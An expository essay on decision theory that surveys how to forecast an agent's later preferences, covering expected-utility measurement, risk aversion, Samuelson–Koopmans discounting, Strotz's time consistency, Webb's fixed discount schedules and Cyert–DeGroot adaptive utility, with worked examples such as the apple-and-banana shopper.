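# Predicting an agent's future preferences when its utility function may change

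## Utility functions, risk and the problem of later preferences

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. Its standard models treat an agent's preferences as fixed, which is awkward for choices whose consequences arrive much later. Someone saving for retirement, an example from Levin's *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006), does not know her future income, health or investment returns, or what her preferences will be.

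Analysts need some forecast of an agent's later preferences. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) describes the usual forecast as the agent's present utility function, sometimes with a discount for delay. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Whether today's numbers are a good guide to those of ten years from now depends on what the numbers measure and what might change.

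### Measuring utility

A lottery, in this field, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. The outcomes can be sums of money but need not be. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry but carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes rank the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4,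 so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes, and there must be some way to determine those sizes.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using an agent's attitude to lotteries to measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between a certain holiday in Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. In general, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best,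 an outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery between the best and the worst.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Choosing between these scales is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

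There is no further freedom, and Levin proves it in a few lines. Take any lottery L. The agent is indifferent between L and some mixture that gives the best option with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. Any expected-utility function V that fits the agent's preferences must then satisfy

V(L) = λV(best) + (1 − λ)V(worst)

The number λ is a fact about the agent. Two such functions can differ only in the values they assign to the best and worst outcomes, which set their origin and unit.

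Two travellers may share every preference over these holidays and every lottery among them, even though one thinks Cardiff a dream come true and the other thinks it the best of a bad lot. Their utility functions are identical, so they give no grounds for saying that Cardiff matters more to one than to the other. The same problem arises when comparing one traveller at thirty and at sixty. Her choices at each age yield a utility function with its own arbitrary origin and unit, and no choice between lotteries at one age reveals how the two units compare. Any model that averages several possible utility functions therefore needs some other source for a way to convert between their units.

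Why should an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function at all? Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that they do if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity.** If M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Levin offers a case that gives people pause: getting $10, getting nothing, and getting killed. Continuity requires that some small enough chance of death, set against the $10, be as good as nothing.
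- **Independence.** If the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and some third lottery to the same mixture of M and that third lottery.

People break the last condition fairly reliably. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, recounts a version of Maurice Allais's paradox that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put to their subjects. Most prefer £3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of £4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that u(3000) is more than 0.8 × u(4000), and the second implies that it is less, so no utility function fits both. An analyst who measures utility with sure prizes can therefore get a different function from one who uses long shots, even if they measure the same person on the same afternoon. When two measurements taken years apart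 disagree, the difference may come from the method rather than from a change in preferences.

### Attitudes to risk

When outcomes are amounts of money, the shape of an agent's utility function describes how the agent feels about risk. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further coin is worth less to a person the richer he already is. A rich man may therefore sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, although the same bet would be foolish for a pauper. A graph of utility against money is concave if it flattens as the amount of money grows, and convex if it steepens.

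An even chance of receiving 1 or 3 has the same average payment as a sure 2. If an agent's utility function is concave, the utility of 2 is above the midpoint between the utilities of 1 and 3, so the agent takes the sure payment and counts as risk-averse. If the function is convex, the utility of 2 is below that midpoint and the agent prefers to gamble. If the function is linear, the agent is indifferent.

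An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that it likes exactly as much as the gamble. The lower this amount, the more the agent dislikes the gamble. With utility √x, the even chance of 1 or 3 has expected utility (1 + 1.732)/2 = 1.366, and the sure amount with that utility is 1.366², or about 1.87. The gamble's expected value is 2, so the agent would give up about 0.13 of expected value to avoid the risk.

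A certainty equivalent belongs to one gamble. To describe the function itself, economists use the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt introduced:

A(x) = −U″(x)/U′(x)

U′ is the slope of the utility function at x, and U″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The measure divides U″ by U′ because doubling the utility function doubles both derivatives without changing the agent's preferences, so their ratio stays the same.

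| Utility function | Shape | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 1 or 3 | A(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | concave | 1.57 | 1 |
| √x | concave | 1.87 | 1/(2x) |
| x | straight | 2 | 0 |
| x² | convex | 2.24 | −1/x |

Pratt proved that two definitions of "more risk-averse" are equivalent. If one agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion is at least as high as another's at every level of money, its certainty equivalent is no higher for any gamble, and the converse also holds. This makes the coefficient convenient for comparing an agent's current utility function with a forecast of its later one.

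It also shows how a change in wealth can look like a change in the utility function. For √x, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion falls as x grows. Wolitzky shows in *Attitudes toward Risk* that an agent with a falling coefficient who accepts a gamble when poor also accepts it at any greater wealth, but an agent who accepts a gamble when rich may refuse it when poor. For example, a √x agent refuses an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10 when it has 20, but accepts when it has 200. An observer who met the agent before and after an inheritance might report that its taste for risk had changed, even though its utility function was √x throughout.

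### Cumulative distribution functions

The cumulative distribution function of an uncertain amount gives, for every x, the probability that the amount is x or less. For the even chance of 1 or 3, it is 0 below 1, 1/2 from 1 up to but not including 3, and 1 from 3 onward.

The most familiar smooth case is the normal distribution, whose density is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Its cumulative function is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest at the mean, where it equals 1/2. It is about 0.16 one standard deviation (the square root of v) below the mean and about 0.84 one standard deviation above it.

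Such a curve never falls and runs from 0 to 1, and so does a utility function with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Bordley and LiCalzi take the resemblance literally and read the utility of x as the probability that x meets a target of which the agent is unsure. Whatever one makes of that reading, a utility function with the normal shape has a very simple coefficient of risk aversion. Its slope U′ is the height of the bell, and the bell's own slope at x is −(x − m)/v times that height, so

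A(x) = (x − m)/v

Above the mean the agent is risk-averse, below it the agent seeks risk, and a larger variance weakens both tendencies.

### Three things a change of preference can mean

A person's choices can change while her utility function stays the same. One cause is new information. With the original umbrella numbers, the walker takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half and leaves it at home when the chance is below. Choices can also change with wealth, as with the √x gambler, or with past consumption. A person who ate fish yesterday and wants meat today may have had a stable taste for variety all along, which a utility function over whole sequences of meals can express. Houlding distinguishes such history-dependent utility from utility that evolves.

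That still leaves three quite different possibilities. Take the traveller who today rates Bangkok at 3/4, and put the holiday a year away.

The holiday may merely be later. She cares a little less about next year's trip than about next week's, and an analyst multiplies all the utilities by, say, 0.9. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff become 0, 0.675 and 0.9. Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up, so in any same-date comparison, a choice between gambles that all pay out at one date, she chooses as she would have chosen before. Only her trade-offs between dates have moved. (The usual case for a constant rate of discount rests on stationarity, roughly the condition that postponing two outcomes equally never reverses the preference between them.)

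Or she may find out what she liked all along. Suppose she has never seen Bangkok, and thinks it equally likely that she would rate it 0.9 or 0.6 on the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her current rating of 3/4 is the average of the two, and after a visit she will replace it with one or the other. Houlding considers this kind of agent, and cites Herbert Simon's remark that an organism cannot know how well it likes cheese before it has eaten some. An average of possible utility functions, weighted by the agent's beliefs about which is its own, is called adaptive utility.

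Alternatively, her tastes may actually change. Suppose she knew Bangkok well and was right to rate it 3/4, but by next year she cannot bear the heat and rates it 0.4. Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and may have an external cause, an internal cause or no particular cause.

All three stories start from the same measured rating of 3/4. Discovery and real change can also end at the same rating. If hers drops to 0.6, we can't tell which of the two happened from her choices among holidays before and after. But she would plan differently beforehand, because a short trial visit before booking a month is worth paying for if she expects to discover her tastes, but not if she already knows them and expects them to drift whatever she does.

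### Predicting a choice and valuing an outcome

The question "What will I want?" has a second ambiguity. An agent asking it may want a prediction of what it will choose at the later date, or guidance on how it should value later outcomes now. An accurate prediction of its choices does not settle how it should value those outcomes now.

Ulysses is the standard case. He would most like to hear the sirens untied and then sail home, but he knows that, untied, he will want to stay on their island for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two ways of planning. A naive Ulysses treats "sail untied, then go home" as an option because it is physically possible, and sets off untied. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts his later choice, rules out that option and orders the crew to tie him to the mast. He uses the prediction to work out where each act will lead, but he ranks the outcomes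 by his present preferences, on which getting home in some discomfort beats a life with the sirens. If he had deferred to the preferences he foresaw, he would have made the same prediction but sailed untied and stayed.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen had people choose in advance between fruit and junk food, and found that how hungry people were when they chose affected what they picked for a future occasion. They count this as a mistake because they think the preferences that should matter are those people will have when the consequences arrive. That view is hard to dispute for a passing state such as hunger, but it is less clearly right for a dieter who orders fruit for next week knowing that she will want crisps. She has predicted her later preference correctly and decided to overrule it, as Ulysses did. Someone who sees only her order cannot tell her from a person who forecast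 badly, so a mismatch between an advance choice and a later wish is not by itself evidence of a poor prediction.

There are three competing approaches to forecasting an agent's later preferences. Let U_t be the utility function that the agent now uses to estimate its preferences at date t. Under discounting, U_t is today's utility function times a factor below one that depends only on the delay, so its shape never changes. In models of uncertain utility, U_t is an average over the utility functions that the agent thinks may be its own, with weights that change as it learns. In target-based models, the agent has an uncertain target instead of a utility function, and it picks the act most likely to meet that target. U_t(x) is then today's probability that x will be enough to meet the target at date t. Bordley and LiCalzi expect an agent to be less sure of a distant target than of its present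 one, so on their account U_t can differ in shape from today's utility function even when the agent has no idea which way its target will move.

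## Axioms for discounting a fixed utility function

The discounting approach goes back to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. An agent that fits his model values a plan that gives it x₀ this year, x₁ next year and so on at

V = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + … = Σ δ^t·u(x_t)

The utility function u is the same at every date. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and some writers express it as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. If δ is 0.9, ρ is about 11% a year, and a unit of utility ten years away counts for about 0.35 of a unit today.

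Samuelson wanted to measure the utility of income, and the sum over dates was a means to that end, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He considered a man who is given money to spend over several years and earns interest on whatever he has not yet spent. If the man maximises discounted utility, his marginal utility of spending at date t will be proportional to e^((π − r)t), where π is his discount rate and r the interest rate. An observer who knows both rates and sees how much he spends at each date can infer the shape of his utility function u. This works only if his tastes stay the same, and Samuelson explicitly assumed a person "whose tastes maintain a certain invariance" throughout. If the man spends more each year because he is acquiring expensive tastes, the observer will attribute the increase to the shape of u.

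Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and he denied any connection between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost immediately, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute its adoption to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, and find that evidence played little part.

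### From axioms to the discounted sum

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did for programs what von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for lotteries. A program is an endless sequence of consumption, with one entry for each year. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five postulates, three of which are continuity, a requirement that the first period matter, and a requirement that there be a best and a worst program. The other two do most of the work:

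- **Independence across periods.** The way the agent trades consumption this year against consumption next year does not depend on what it will consume after that.
- **Stationarity.** If two programs start with the same consumption, dropping that first year and bringing everything else a year closer leaves the preference between them as it was.

Under stationarity, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

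The derivation is worth following, because it reveals where the fixed utility function comes from. Independence, which stationarity extends to every group of years, lets an analyst write the value of a program as

v₀(x₀) + v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …

with a separate function for each year. So far the agent may have quite different tastes for year five and year zero. Now put the same consumption in front of two programs, so that everything in them happens a year later. By stationarity their ranking stays the same, which means that the functions v₁, v₂, v₃, … rank the original programs exactly as v₀, v₁, v₂, … do. Two such sums can rank all programs alike only if they differ by a common unit and some added constants. Hence v₁ is δ times v₀, v₂ is δ times v₁, and so on, with the same δ each time and ignoring the constants. Every year's function is therefore a scaled copy of the first. For the sum over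 an endless future to converge, δ must be below one, so the agent is impatient.

In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) corrected Koopmans' mathematics, which had accidentally ruled out unbounded utility functions. In their version, the preferences determine δ uniquely and u up to the choice of origin and unit.

Koopmans did not think the conditions were realistic. He saw no clear reason to assume that goods consumed in different periods don't affect one another's value, and Samuelson remarked that yesterday's wine could affect how a person trades off wine against milk today. According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans wanted only to show that certain well-specified conditions logically imply impatience, but his axioms made the model seem legitimate.

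### Why discounting preserves same-date comparisons

These programs contain no risk. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, points out that a utility function measured from trade-offs between dates need not match one measured from gambles. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to lotteries. Applied work usually uses one function u for both trade-offs and gambles, and we do the same here.

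Let f and g be gambles that both pay out at date t, and let K be the discounted utility of everything the agent consumes at other dates, which is the same whichever gamble it takes. Write E[u(f)] for the expected utility of f. Then

V(f) = K + δ^t·E[u(f)]

V(g) = K + δ^t·E[u(g)]

V(f) − V(g) = δ^t·(E[u(f)] − E[u(g)])

Since δ^t is positive, the agent prefers f to g exactly when E[u(f)] > E[u(g)], regardless of the delay. The certainty equivalent of f, paid on the same date, is the sum c for which δ^t·u(c) = δ^t·E[u(f)]. The δ^t cancels, leaving u(c) = E[u(f)], so c is the same as if f were paid today. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion is also unchanged, because multiplying by δ^t only rescales u.

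Suppose an agent has u(x) = √x, a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of winning a prize of 100 or 400. It spends the prize in the year it arrives and has nothing else to spend.

| Delay | Discounted utility of 100 and 400 | Discounted expected utility | Certainty equivalent, paid on the same date | Sure sum today of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 20 | 15 | 225 | 225 |
| 1 year | 9 and 18 | 13.5 | 225 | 182 |
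| 10 years | 3.49 and 6.97 | 5.23 | 225 | 27 |

The agent would sell the ten-year gamble for 27 paid today or 225 paid in ten years. Discounting reduces the price to less than an eighth without changing the agent's attitude to risk.

The proof works with any positive weight in place of δ^t, so the column of 225s would be the same whether people discount at a constant rate or at one that falls with the delay, a question economists have argued over at length. The delay also drops out of any comparison between gambles on one date in Strotz's formula, which uses one function for gambles and another for trade-offs between dates.

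### What the axioms assume about changing tastes

Suppose the traveller who rates Bangkok at 3/4 foresees that she will rate it at 0.4 in a year. For a trip next month, she chooses Bangkok over an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, but for a trip next year, she chooses the even chance. No discount factor can produce both choices, because her preference reverses when both options are delayed by the same amount. Her choices violate stationarity, but they are sensible given the change she foresees.

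If she does not see the change coming, or sees it and decides to overrule it, her choices today can satisfy every one of the axioms. Her tastes will change regardless. Stationarity thus excludes changes that an agent foresees and plans around, but it can't show that an agent's tastes will stay put, because it concerns preferences held on a single date. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* separates it from two conditions that involve a second date. Suppose someone is indifferent today between 100 now and 120 in a week:

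- **Stationarity** requires that today she also be indifferent between 100 in a year and 120 in a year and a week.
- **Invariance** requires that in a year's time she be indifferent between 100 then and 120 a week later.
- **Consistency** requires that any indifference she has today between two payments on fixed calendar dates still hold when she considers the same payments later.

Any two of these properties imply the third. An experimenter who asks all the questions in one session can test only stationarity. In the few studies that questioned people again later, many of those who changed their minds had not violated stationarity.

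A measured discount rate may also partly reflect expected changes in taste. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt about whether one will still want it, and reserve "time preference" for a preference for utility now over utility later. Someone who expects to tire of opera will pay little today for a ticket to a performance in ten years, and an analyst could record this as impatience. But because the model applies one discount factor to all goods, it can represent a general loss of interest but not a shift from opera to gardening.

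### When plans survive reconsideration

Strotz asked when an agent that makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later, if nothing unexpected happens. He let the weight on a future date depend on its distance from the present, so the weight on a given date changes as that date approaches. Suppose the weights are 1 for now, 1/2 for a year away and 1/3 for two years away, and the agent can have either 10 units of utility next year or 16 the year after. Today these options are worth 5 and 5.33, so the agent plans to wait for the 16. A year later they are worth 10 and 8, so it takes the 10.

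To avoid such reversals, the relative weight of any two dates must be the same no matter when the agent compares them. In Strotz's example, the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 must be the same in 1956 as in 1957. If the weight depends only on the delay, the ratio between one year's weight and the next must therefore be constant, which gives δ^t. Strotz thus showed that, among such discount functions, only those with a constant rate keep every plan consistent.

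The agent in the example changed its plan although its utility function stayed the same. Strotz makes the same point about a man who abandons yesterday's plan, "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way" but because his discount function has shifted forward in time. An abandoned plan is therefore poor evidence that tastes have changed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme case with an artificial agent that cares only about the next two steps. It can stop and collect a reward of 1/2, or continue and collect 2/3 a step later, and the reward keeps rising towards 1 as long as it waits. At each step it plans to stop at the next one, so it never collects anything.

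Lattimore and Hutter also let the discount weights change with the agent's age. Plans then stay consistent if and only if each new set of weights is a multiple of the original set over the dates that remain. For example, an agent can meet this condition without discounting at a constant rate if it cares equally about every year up to a known final year and not at all about later years.

Strotz's result allows tastes to change in more ways than the discounted sum does. His utility function can depend on past and future consumption and on the calendar date, so a person may value champagne more on her birthday. It must not depend on the date at which the agent makes its plan. If it does, Strotz says, his analysis still holds for any single planning date, provided the agent ignores how the function will later change.

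### Changing utility under a fixed discount schedule

Public institutions often keep the same discount schedule while the officials who apply it, and their priorities, change. The US Office of Management and Budget suggests a discount rate of 2% a year for public projects, and the British Treasury uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) asks what principle could justify keeping the schedule when the utility function changes.

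In Webb's model, a planner at date a has a utility function u_a, which may differ from those at other dates. The discount function D is the same at every date and depends only on the delay. To value a plan, the planner multiplies the utility of each outcome that lasts from s to t by D(s − a) − D(t − a), then adds up the results over all outcomes.

Suppose D(t) = 0.9^t, and an official thinks a car-free city centre is better than one open to traffic. The city can close the centre to cars for the coming year, or for some period that starts a year from now. The coming year has weight 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The later period has the same weight if it ends when D has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, about 2.12 years from now, so it must last about 13.4 months. Both options then gain 0.1 × (u(car-free) − u(open)), and the official is indifferent between them however large the difference in utility is.

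A successor who wants the cars back will also be indifferent between a year of open streets now and 13.4 months of them starting in a year. Webb's general test, the time tradeoff, allows the rest of the two plans to differ. It starts with two plans between which the planner is indifferent, one with the worse outcome in one interval and the other with the worse outcome in another interval. It then replaces the worse outcome with the better one in each of those intervals. If the planner is still indifferent, the two intervals have equal weight.

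Time tradeoff invariance requires that if two time intervals have equal weight today, they also have equal weight for a later planner once both are shifted later by the same amount as the planning date. The test can use new outcomes chosen to suit the later planner's tastes. Webb proves that this condition, together with completeness, transitivity and some monotonicity and continuity conditions, is equivalent to the existence of one discount function D for all dates and a possibly different utility function u_a for each date a. The preferences determine D uniquely, while the origin and unit of each u_a can be chosen separately.

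A constant discount rate requires one more condition, which Webb calls time tradeoff consistency. If intervals fixed on the calendar have equal weight today, they must still have equal weight at a later planning date. The American schedule meets this condition and the British one does not. For the utility function to stay the same as well, preferences between whole plans must not change when the plans and the planning date move together. This is the invariance condition again, and Webb notes that a 2015 experiment by Yoram Halevy rejected it except when the stakes were low. That rejection alone does not show that tastes changed, since the discount function may have changed instead. Time tradeoffs can distinguish the two explanations because they do not depend on the utility function.

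An institution can therefore commit to a discount schedule without claiming that anybody's tastes are fixed, and a steady discount rate is not evidence that people will want the same things later. However, the theorem does not help predict how their tastes will change. Each planner applies the current utility function to the entire future as if it would last forever, an assumption Witsenhausen calls assumed permanence, so the forecast for any later date is still today's function, rescaled.

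### Habits

Some changes are easy to foresee because the agent's own consumption causes them. In a simple model of habit formation, the utility of this year's spending depends on how far it exceeds a level set by last year's spending. Suppose the agent with utility √x now has utility √(x − h), where h is half of what it spent the year before. Suppose also that it is in the last year of its plan, so its spending can't affect later utility. If it spent nothing the year before, its certainty equivalent for the even chance of 100 or 400 is 225, as in the table. If it spent 150, h is 75 and the certainty equivalent falls to about 208.

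The agent's comparisons between options at the same date have changed, but one formula covers both cases, and an agent that knows the formula can plan for the effect. Frederick and colleagues therefore class habit formation as a dependence between periods rather than a change in the utility function. Habit formation violates independence, the axiom that Samuelson and Koopmans already doubted. Strotz's consistency result can still hold, because last year's spending is the same whatever date the agent plans from.

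### The case for a fixed utility function

Frederick and colleagues think most economists would admit that preferences change over time and that assuming otherwise is often a convenience. An analyst who makes this assumption needs only one discount factor and one utility function, which they can estimate today by asking a few questions about lotteries. They don't have to assign probabilities to the tastes the agent might have in 2040 or convert between the units of different utility functions. A constant discount rate also guarantees that the agent will stick to its plans as long as its tastes don't change. For a decision about next month, or about goods whose appeal has been steady for years, a more elaborate model may add more guesswork than accuracy.

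If the analyst asks only about single payments at different dates, many pairs of discount factor and utility function fit the answers equally well, as Fievet notes. A discount factor of 0.9 with utility √x ranks all such payments the same way as a factor of 0.81 with utility x, since squaring 0.9^t·√x gives 0.81^t·x. Yet the agent with utility √x is risk-averse, while the agent with utility x is indifferent to risk. The analyst can tell them apart by asking about lotteries on a single date, and under this model any date will do.

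That last feature makes the approach easy to test. An agent with a fixed utility function and the same wealth at both dates must name the same certainty equivalent for a gamble next week as for the same gamble in ten years, provided the sure sum arrives when the gamble pays out. If people reliably name different sums, no discount schedule can explain the difference. A target-based model would predict such a difference if the target is less certain for later dates.

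## Axioms for a utility function the agent is still learning

Someone who has never eaten a banana may not know how much she would like one. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a model for such cases in 1975. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), they point out that the usual theory allows people to revise their probabilities when they get new information, but doesn't provide for revising their utilities. In their model, an agent is also unsure of its own tastes and can learn about them.

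Suppose the agent's true tastes are one of θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ, and write u(r|θ) for the utility of a reward r if its tastes are θ. The adaptive utility of r is the average

AU(r) = P(θ₁)u(r|θ₁) + P(θ₂)u(r|θ₂) + … + P(θₙ)u(r|θₙ)

where P(θ) is the agent's present probability that its tastes are θ. When it observes something, z, that bears on its tastes, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(θ|z) = P(z|θ)P(θ)/P(z)

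Putting the new probabilities into the same average gives a new adaptive utility. The true θ never changes. Houlding calls it the agent's state of mind and takes it to stand for a complete ranking of lotteries, which the agent can't choose. Uncertainty about θ is different from uncertainty about the reward itself. A shopper may not know whether a banana is ripe, and ordinary expected utility can handle that. When θ is uncertain, she may know everything about the banana except whether she likes it.

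If the agent has only one decision to make, it behaves exactly as if AU were a fixed utility function. The two models predict different behavior when the agent has several decisions to make and can learn between them.

### The apple and the banana

Houlding's main example is a shopper who buys one piece of fruit for lunch each day. An apple always gives her 1 unit of utility. A banana gives her 2 if she likes bananas and 0 if she doesn't, and she will find out which by eating one. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she dislikes them. The adaptive utility of a banana is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so she should choose the apple if she is buying only one lunch.

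With two lunches to buy, her main plans are these:

| Plan | Total if she likes bananas (40%) | Total if she dislikes them (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple both days | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple, then banana | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Banana, then whichever fruit she prefers | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |

She should eat the banana first. As food it is worth 0.2 less to her than an apple, but once she knows her tastes, her second lunch is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average instead of 1, a gain of 0.4. If she eats the banana on the second day, she learns just as much but has no lunch left on which to use the knowledge.

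For n lunches and a probability p that she dislikes bananas, starting with a banana gives p(n − 1) + 2n(1 − p) on average, while eating apples every day gives n. Starting with a banana is better when p < n/(n + 1). At p = 0.9, the two plans tie over nine lunches, and starting with a banana is better over ten or more. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such experimenting as an investment in information. Free samples make sense for the same reason, since a customer who already knew her tastes would learn nothing from one.

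One banana may not be enough to tell the shopper how much she likes bananas, perhaps because it was underripe. In another version of the example, a banana is worth either 1.5 or 0.5, the shopper puts the chance of 1.5 at 40%, and her impression after eating one is right 70% of the time. Over three lunches, starting with a banana gives about 3.02 on average, against 3 for three apples. If her impression were always right, starting with a banana would give 3.3 on average.

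Cyert and DeGroot suggested that an agent might also learn without putting a number on what she felt, by noticing only whether an experience was better or worse than she expected. Houlding applies this to the owner of a machine that is out of order half the time. She doesn't know how much this will bother her, but on average she expects to lose about 0.51 units of utility in each period that she keeps it. A perfect replacement would cost 1.5 units now, 1 next period or 0.5 in the third and last period. If she relied on her present estimate alone, she would replace the machine at once, since waiting one period would raise her expected loss from 1.5 to 1.51. If she can learn, she does better to keep it for one period, then replace it if the experience was worse than expected and otherwise keep it to the end, which reduces her average loss to just over 1.4.

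To find the best plan, the agent works backwards from its last decision and determines the best choice after every possible history. The number of histories grows quickly. One of Houlding's examples has only three decisions, but there can be 10,000 histories by the last one. Houlding considers this the greatest obstacle to using the theory in practice. *A conjugate class of utility functions for sequential decision problems* (Houlding, Coolen and Bolger, 2015) explores a class of utility functions that keeps the calculations simple.

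### Learning that does not depend on the first choice

Houlding thinks, contrary to Cyert and DeGroot, that the prospect of learning should not affect an agent's first choice when that choice has no influence on what it will learn. Suppose a free sample of banana will arrive this evening whatever the shopper buys today. Tomorrow's lunch is then worth 1.4 on average either way, so she should buy the apple, which is the better fruit for today.

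This reply works only if today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options. Suppose the shop also sells a two-day supply of apples that is worth 2.3 to her, counting a discount, and that buying it rules out a banana tomorrow. If no sample is coming, she should take the deal, because her best alternative, starting with a banana, is worth only 2.2. If a sample is coming, she should buy a single apple and wait, which is worth 1 + 1.4 = 2.4. The prospect of learning changes her first choice, even though she will get the same sample whichever she buys. So Cyert and DeGroot's claim is right for some choices that commit the agent, and Houlding's is right when the later options and their utilities don't depend on the first choice.

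### Today's average of tomorrow's utility

An agent that is only learning its tastes can expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Take any reward r, and suppose the agent will observe some z before tomorrow. Its adaptive utility tomorrow will be the sum over θ of P(θ|z)u(r|θ). Averaging this over everything it might observe gives

E[AU tomorrow(r)] = Σ_z P(z) Σ_θ P(θ|z)u(r|θ)

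= Σ_θ u(r|θ) Σ_z P(z)P(θ|z)

= Σ_θ u(r|θ)P(θ)

= AU today(r)

The third line follows because P(z)P(θ|z) is the joint probability of θ and z, and summing it over every z gives the probability of θ.

We can check this with the shopper whose impression is unreliable. Her first banana has a 46% chance of seeming good, which would raise her estimate of a banana's utility to about 1.109, and a 54% chance of seeming bad, which would lower it to about 0.722. The weighted average is 0.46 × 1.109 + 0.54 × 0.722 ≈ 0.9, which is her current estimate.

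The same holds for gambles, because the utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its prizes. So an analyst who wants a single utility function U_t for an agent that is only learning can use the average forecast, which is today's adaptive utility function (times a discount factor, if the agent discounts). The agent may still choose differently later. The shopper prefers an apple for today's lunch, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that she will prefer bananas once she has tried one. Learning can still help her, because she can pick the better fruit once she knows which it is, even though each fruit's average utility is the same as before.

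The result gives a way to distinguish learning about one's preferences from a change in them. If the traveller rates Bangkok at 3/4 but expects to rate it at 0.4 next year, learning can't explain the difference, because if she expected to discover that Bangkok was worth 0.4, she should already rate it at 0.4. Houlding compares this to Michael Goldstein's principle of temporal coherence for beliefs, which says that an agent's present probability for an event should equal the probability it expects, on average, to hold later.

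Cyert and DeGroot thought learning could also explain fads, since people may drop a product after finding out how much they like it. Houlding thinks it more likely that their tastes really change. If buyers know from the start that they will tire of a product, the result favours Houlding's explanation.

All of this requires that the later utility functions share a scale with today's. Suppose apples and bananas are the only rewards, and an analyst scores the better one 1 and the worse one 0 at each date. If the banana scores 0 today and will score 1 tomorrow with probability 0.4, rescaling alone raises its expected score from 0 to 0.4.

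### Does learning explain the Allais paradox?

In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a small chance of £4,000 to a slightly larger chance of £3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning £4,000 has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of £3,000 is above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8. Cyert and DeGroot attribute such paradoxes to the assumption that utilities stay fixed while people learn.

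For this to work, people must learn something about their tastes between the two questions. If their beliefs about θ are the same for both, adaptive utility is just a utility function and can't fit both answers. Houlding objects that people would have to learn their preferences merely from being offered two lotteries. (Cyert and DeGroot accept something like this elsewhere, in an example where a person selling a house no longer wants to sell at the asking price once a buyer offers it.) Houlding thinks that people who give the paradoxical answers have mostly failed to see what the axioms imply for their choices.

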